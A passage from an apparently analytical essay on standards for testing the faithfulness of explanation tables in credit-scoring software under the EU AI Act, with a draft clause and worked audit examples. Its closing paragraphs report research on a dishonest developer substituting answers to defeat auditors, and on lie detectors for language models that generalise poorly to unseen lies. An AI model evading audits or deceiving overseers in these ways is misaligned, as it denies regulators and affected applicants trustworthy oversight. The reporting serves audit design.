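The second design fits the AI Act most closely, because Article 9 already requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand. A provider would choose a metric that suited its model, explain why, and declare the score and the settings. The design's main weakness is that a provider can write a plausible justification for almost any metric, so the standard would need criteria for judging justifications.

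Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, proposed four such criteria for the draft AI Act:

- Risk-focused: the metric helps establish whether explanations let people assess risks to fundamental rights.
- Model-agnostic: it works for every kind of AI that the Act covers.
- Goal-aware: it can adapt to different readers and high-risk uses.
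- Intelligible and accessible: people can obtain information about the metric and reproduce its results.

No family of metrics clearly met all four criteria. The survey judged metrics of cause and effect, such as fidelity, to be too narrow in purpose, and user studies to be flexible but expensive and hard to reproduce. The closest match was a family that measures how well information can answer readers' questions. Two of the survey's authors had devised the metric that represented this family.

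The criteria also omit faithfulness. The survey treats truthfulness as separate from explainability, so a metric could meet all four criteria and still give a high score to a clear, detailed but false account of a refusal. A standard that used the criteria would have to add faithfulness, because the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure a company actually applied.

Krutský and colleagues put faithfulness first, calling an unfaithful explanation "useless at best". They then choose further qualities according to the application and the reader. A person refused a loan needs an explanation that is easy to understand and suggests what to change, while a bank checking the model against its own expertise needs one that is stable and easy to compare with what experts know. This approach gives providers a sensible structure for a justification, although it contains no measurements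 or thresholds. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is also risky, because a faithful explanation of a bad model may look wrong to an expert.

### A compliance score for explanation methods

In 2026, Sovrano and colleagues turned such qualities into a score. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, using the research literature. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers revised all of them. They also gave each property a weight for each part of the AI Act, with 1 if they considered it mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required. To score a method, they took the weighted average of its ratings within each category of properties, then averaged the results across categories. A method is eligible only if it suits the kind of explanation the provision calls for, so a method that only describes the whole model is ineligible for Article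 86.

For Articles 13 and 14, the categories are faithfulness and robustness. SHAP's ratings for the three faithfulness properties are 5, 5 and 3, and its two robustness ratings are both 4. Dividing each rating by 5 gives:

Faithfulness = (0.75 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.88

Robustness = (1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8) / (1 + 1) = 0.80

Compliance score = (0.88 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.84

SHAP scores highest, at 0.84, ahead of a related rule-based method called RuleSHAP at 0.70. But this score is for SHAP in general, so every lender that used SHAP would get it, including one with a badly chosen baseline. The scale also inflates the scores of weak methods, because a rating of 1 means that a method lacks the property entirely, yet it contributes 0.2 instead of zero.

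Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the ranking stayed the same. They did not similarly test the ratings, which are at least as open to dispute. If reviewers gave SHAP a 3 for stability instead of a 4, its score would fall to 0.79. The researchers say the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only relative to the other methods they rated. Within those limits, a score could help a provider justify its choice of method, but the provider would still have to test the tables its software produces.

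### A checklist for declaring the result

A committee could adapt the ten-item checklist from Sarpong and Commey for the declaration. The checklist covers the model and the output to be explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the meaning of a missing feature, the sampling design, the method's mathematical guarantees, and the computing budget and random seeds. It also calls for a sanity check, metrics of faithfulness and stability, and a list of known weaknesses.

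The checklist's example entry is for a credit-risk model with 14 features. It lists the baseline of 1,000 reference records, the explanations' pass on a randomisation check, and a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71. An auditor could learn a lot from this one-paragraph entry.

The same example shows the limits of disclosure. The checklist includes reporting at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, but the credit example gives only an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is an average squared error, and the stated output is the probability of default. If the score uses that scale, its square root gives a typical error of about 11 percentage points, which is large for a bank that refuses applicants whose probability of default is above 20%. The checklist sets no pass mark, so a provider could disclose this figure and still comply. Sarpong and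 Commey propose the checklist for researchers, and a standard would have to turn its items into requirements.

### Could the provider test people instead?

A provider that can choose its own metric might skip computed scores and measure whether loan officers make better decisions with the tables. This is the most relevant test available for Article 14. Sarpong and Commey write that evaluations in real applications are often the most useful for decisions, but also rare, expensive and statistically weak.

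Suppose officers catch 50% of wrong refusals without the table and the provider hopes they will catch 60% with it. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 385 judgements of wrong refusals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty officers per group could supply these by each reviewing about twenty wrong refusals, mixed with correct refusals. One officer's judgements tend to resemble each other, so a real trial would need more officers.

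A provider that sells to many banks could afford such a trial once, but probably not every time it retrained its model. Instead, a trial could establish what level of faithfulness helps officers, and the provider could then use a computed metric to check that each new version stays above that level. This works only if the score still relates to officers' decisions in the same way after retraining, so the provider would need to repeat the trial occasionally.

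### A check that can only reject

The third design looks for clearly bad explanations instead of a good score. Laboratories often include a negative control, a sample that should produce no signal, to make sure that a positive result is meaningful. For explanations, the control can be a table that should not fit the case.

One such control is another applicant's table. The tester replaces the refused applicant's features as usual, then scores both tables against the resulting drops. The applicant's own table should usually score better. If the software gives everyone the same table, the two tables tie every time. With ties counting as half, the software scores 50%, the same as chance, and the tester rejects it.

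The second control adapts Adebayo and colleagues' data randomisation test, which uses another model trained on the same applicants with their repayment outcomes shuffled. If tables made for this other model fit the real model as well as its own tables do, the explanations depend little on what the real model learned.

The pass mark for both controls is set by chance, which makes it far easier to justify than 0.70. There is also some evidence that the metric suits the first control. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiments, intact explanations almost always had a higher faithfulness correlation than shuffled ones. But they shuffled effects among many cases, and refused applicants may resemble each other more closely than those cases did. If nearly everyone in the sample has too much debt, another person's table may score almost as well as the right one.

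The check can also reject a legitimate explanation of a different kind. A table of a scorecard's weights is the same for every applicant, so it would tie with its control, which is another applicant's table. The standard must therefore define what the numbers in the table mean before applying the check. Most importantly, passing establishes very little, because a table only slightly better than another applicant's would pass, and an officer might still find it useless.

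### Documents without a required score

Under the fourth design, an assessor judges how the provider develops and checks its explanations. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for this kind of assessment, not one specific to explanations. Outside assessors interview people ranging from the organisation's leaders to those the system affects. They compare the answers and the technical evidence with a matrix of good practice, then write a report with recommendations. The researchers tried the framework on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it.

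An interview can uncover problems that no faithfulness metric would detect. For example, a loan officer might mention that staff never open the table because the software hides it behind two menus. The early trials suggest that the framework is usable, but Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes. Two assessors might also rate the same process differently, but under a harmonised standard they could verify whether the provider held the interviews, ran the tests and kept the records.

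*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a documented process with published numbers. Companies would assess themselves on fairness and explainability every year, using a public platform, and an outside body would audit the results. The paper calls for standardised explanation metrics, adapted to each field and supplemented by human judgement, but its proposal is much more detailed on fairness. For explanations it suggests measures such as satisfaction scales, and a table could score well on those by reassuring officers without informing them.

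An assessment could also drop explanations and test the system's behaviour instead, as Bordt and colleagues advise. This is often the better approach for discrimination. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used 1,650 small classifiers to train automated auditors to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a large enough auditing model, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal activity made little difference. An authority that suspects a lender of discrimination should therefore ask for many test cases before it asks for explanations.

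Article 14, however, concerns what the officer can understand. A model's tables may list the wrong reasons for individual refusals even if the model treats every group equally. Behavioural tests can still check particular statements, such as a claim that an applicant would have been approved with half the debt.

### A model clause for credit scoring

A standard can combine these designs. The draft below lets the provider declare its own minimum, sets the test method and adds the two negative controls. It is an illustration, and a committee would have to test the numbers before adopting them.

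1. Purpose. This clause covers tables of contributions that credit-scoring software shows to loan officers with a refusal. It supports the requirement in Article 14 that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. It does not cover a bank's explanations to applicants.
2. Metrics. Before testing, the provider shall declare a minimum average faithfulness correlation and give evidence that tables at this level help loan officers. The contributions in each table shall add up, to within half a percentage point, to the difference between the applicant's estimate and the average estimate for the reference applicants.
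3. Settings. The tester shall record the probability of default and replace every possible group of three features. The replacement values shall come from 20 reference applicants whom the model approved with estimates within two percentage points of the cut-off. Someone outside the development team shall draw these applicants, and 250 refused ones, at random from records that the developers have not used.
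4. Negative controls. For each refused applicant, the tester shall also score another refused applicant's table and a table from a model trained on shuffled outcomes. The applicant's own table shall beat each control more often than chance, with ties counting as half.
5. Uncertainty. The provider shall calculate the expanded uncertainty from sampling and random seeds, with about 95% coverage. It may claim conformity only if the average score minus this uncertainty reaches the declared minimum. If the average alone reaches the minimum, the provider may repeat the test once with 1,000 new refused applicants.
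6. Records. The provider shall keep the software versions, data, seeds and results of every run, including failed ones. It shall also report the score with the average applicant as the baseline.
7. Retesting. The provider shall repeat the test after any change to the model, its features, the cut-off or the explanation software, and at least once a year.

The reference applicants are close to the cut-off because an officer reviewing a refusal wants to know what separated this person from someone the bank accepted. The second half of point 2 is there because faithfulness correlation ignores scale. Point 5 includes a repeat because general guidance doesn't specify what to do after an inconclusive result. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* counts sampling among the sources of uncertainty but gives no rule for this case. The repeat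 slightly raises the chance of a wrong pass, from 2.5% to about 3.7% for a system exactly at the minimum.

### How an auditor would apply the clause

Suppose a supplier declares a minimum of 0.70 and reports a score of 0.76 with an uncertainty of 0.04. The lower bound of the score is 0.72, which is above the minimum, so the supplier claims conformity. An auditor, working for an authority or for a bank that bought the software, first checks the evidence for the minimum. If the file contains only a statement that 0.70 is "common in the literature", the supplier has not met point 2, however good its score.

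Next, the auditor draws a new sample of 250 refused applicants and gets 0.73, also with an uncertainty of 0.04. The two scores differ by 0.03, and their combined uncertainty allows a difference of about 0.06, so there is no reason to suspect the supplier of misreporting. But the auditor's lower bound is 0.69, so the result is inconclusive. Under the same repeat rule, the auditor tests 1,000 more applicants and gets 0.74 with an uncertainty of 0.03. The lower bound is now 0.71, so the software passes this part of the clause.

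The auditor then turns to the negative controls. With 250 applicants, the auditor can be confident that a win rate is better than chance only if it exceeds about 56%. The applicants' own tables beat other people's tables 81% of the time, but they beat the tables from the shuffled model only 52% of the time. The software may be giving the largest contributions to whichever features are furthest from the reference applicants' values. Such features often have large effects, which would explain the good average score, but the tables add almost no information about what the model has learned. The auditor therefore rejects them despite their average score of 0.74.

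Even a system that passes both controls can produce some poor tables, because the clause sets a minimum only for the average. Faithfulness correlation can be calculated for one applicant at a time, so a stricter standard could require the software to score each new table and warn the loan officer about the worst ones. Because the settings are published, a supplier can also design its tables for the test, which is one reason for point 2 to require evidence from loan officers.

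### Access, data and computing power

Testing the clause takes modest computing power. With twelve features there are 220 groups of three, and each group needs 20 runs of the model, one for each reference applicant. With the original estimate, that is 4,401 runs per refused applicant and about 1.1 million for 250. If one run takes a millisecond, the whole test takes 18 minutes. Producing the tables can take longer, because an exact Shapley calculation with twelve features and 20 references needs about 82,000 runs per applicant, or nearly six hours for the sample. Faster methods exist for some types of model.

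The auditor also needs the model's probability for each applicant, the explanation software and suitable applicant records. An interface that returned only "approve" or "refuse" would be of little use, because most replacements would leave the decision unchanged. The shuffled-outcome control also requires the training data and the training procedure, so the supplier might have to run it while the auditor watches.

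Auditors also need to know whether the answers come from the real model. In a second experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they had or how large their auditing model was. Seeing the raw score and the internal activity raised the average result to only about 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These were small classifiers with five inputs, and the dishonest answers were designed to be hard to detect. Giving the auditor a sealed copy of the software to run would be safer and need not reveal the model's parameters.

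None of the study's three tasks involved scoring explanations. The third suggests that one access rule would not suit every audit. In that task, Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors for four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The detectors averaged 0.90 on the same scale when trained on 3,000 transcripts without the model's internal activity, and 0.92 when trained on 100 transcripts and one layer of that activity. But detectors that scored 0.99 with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not seen in training, and for some kinds, more access made them less accurate.
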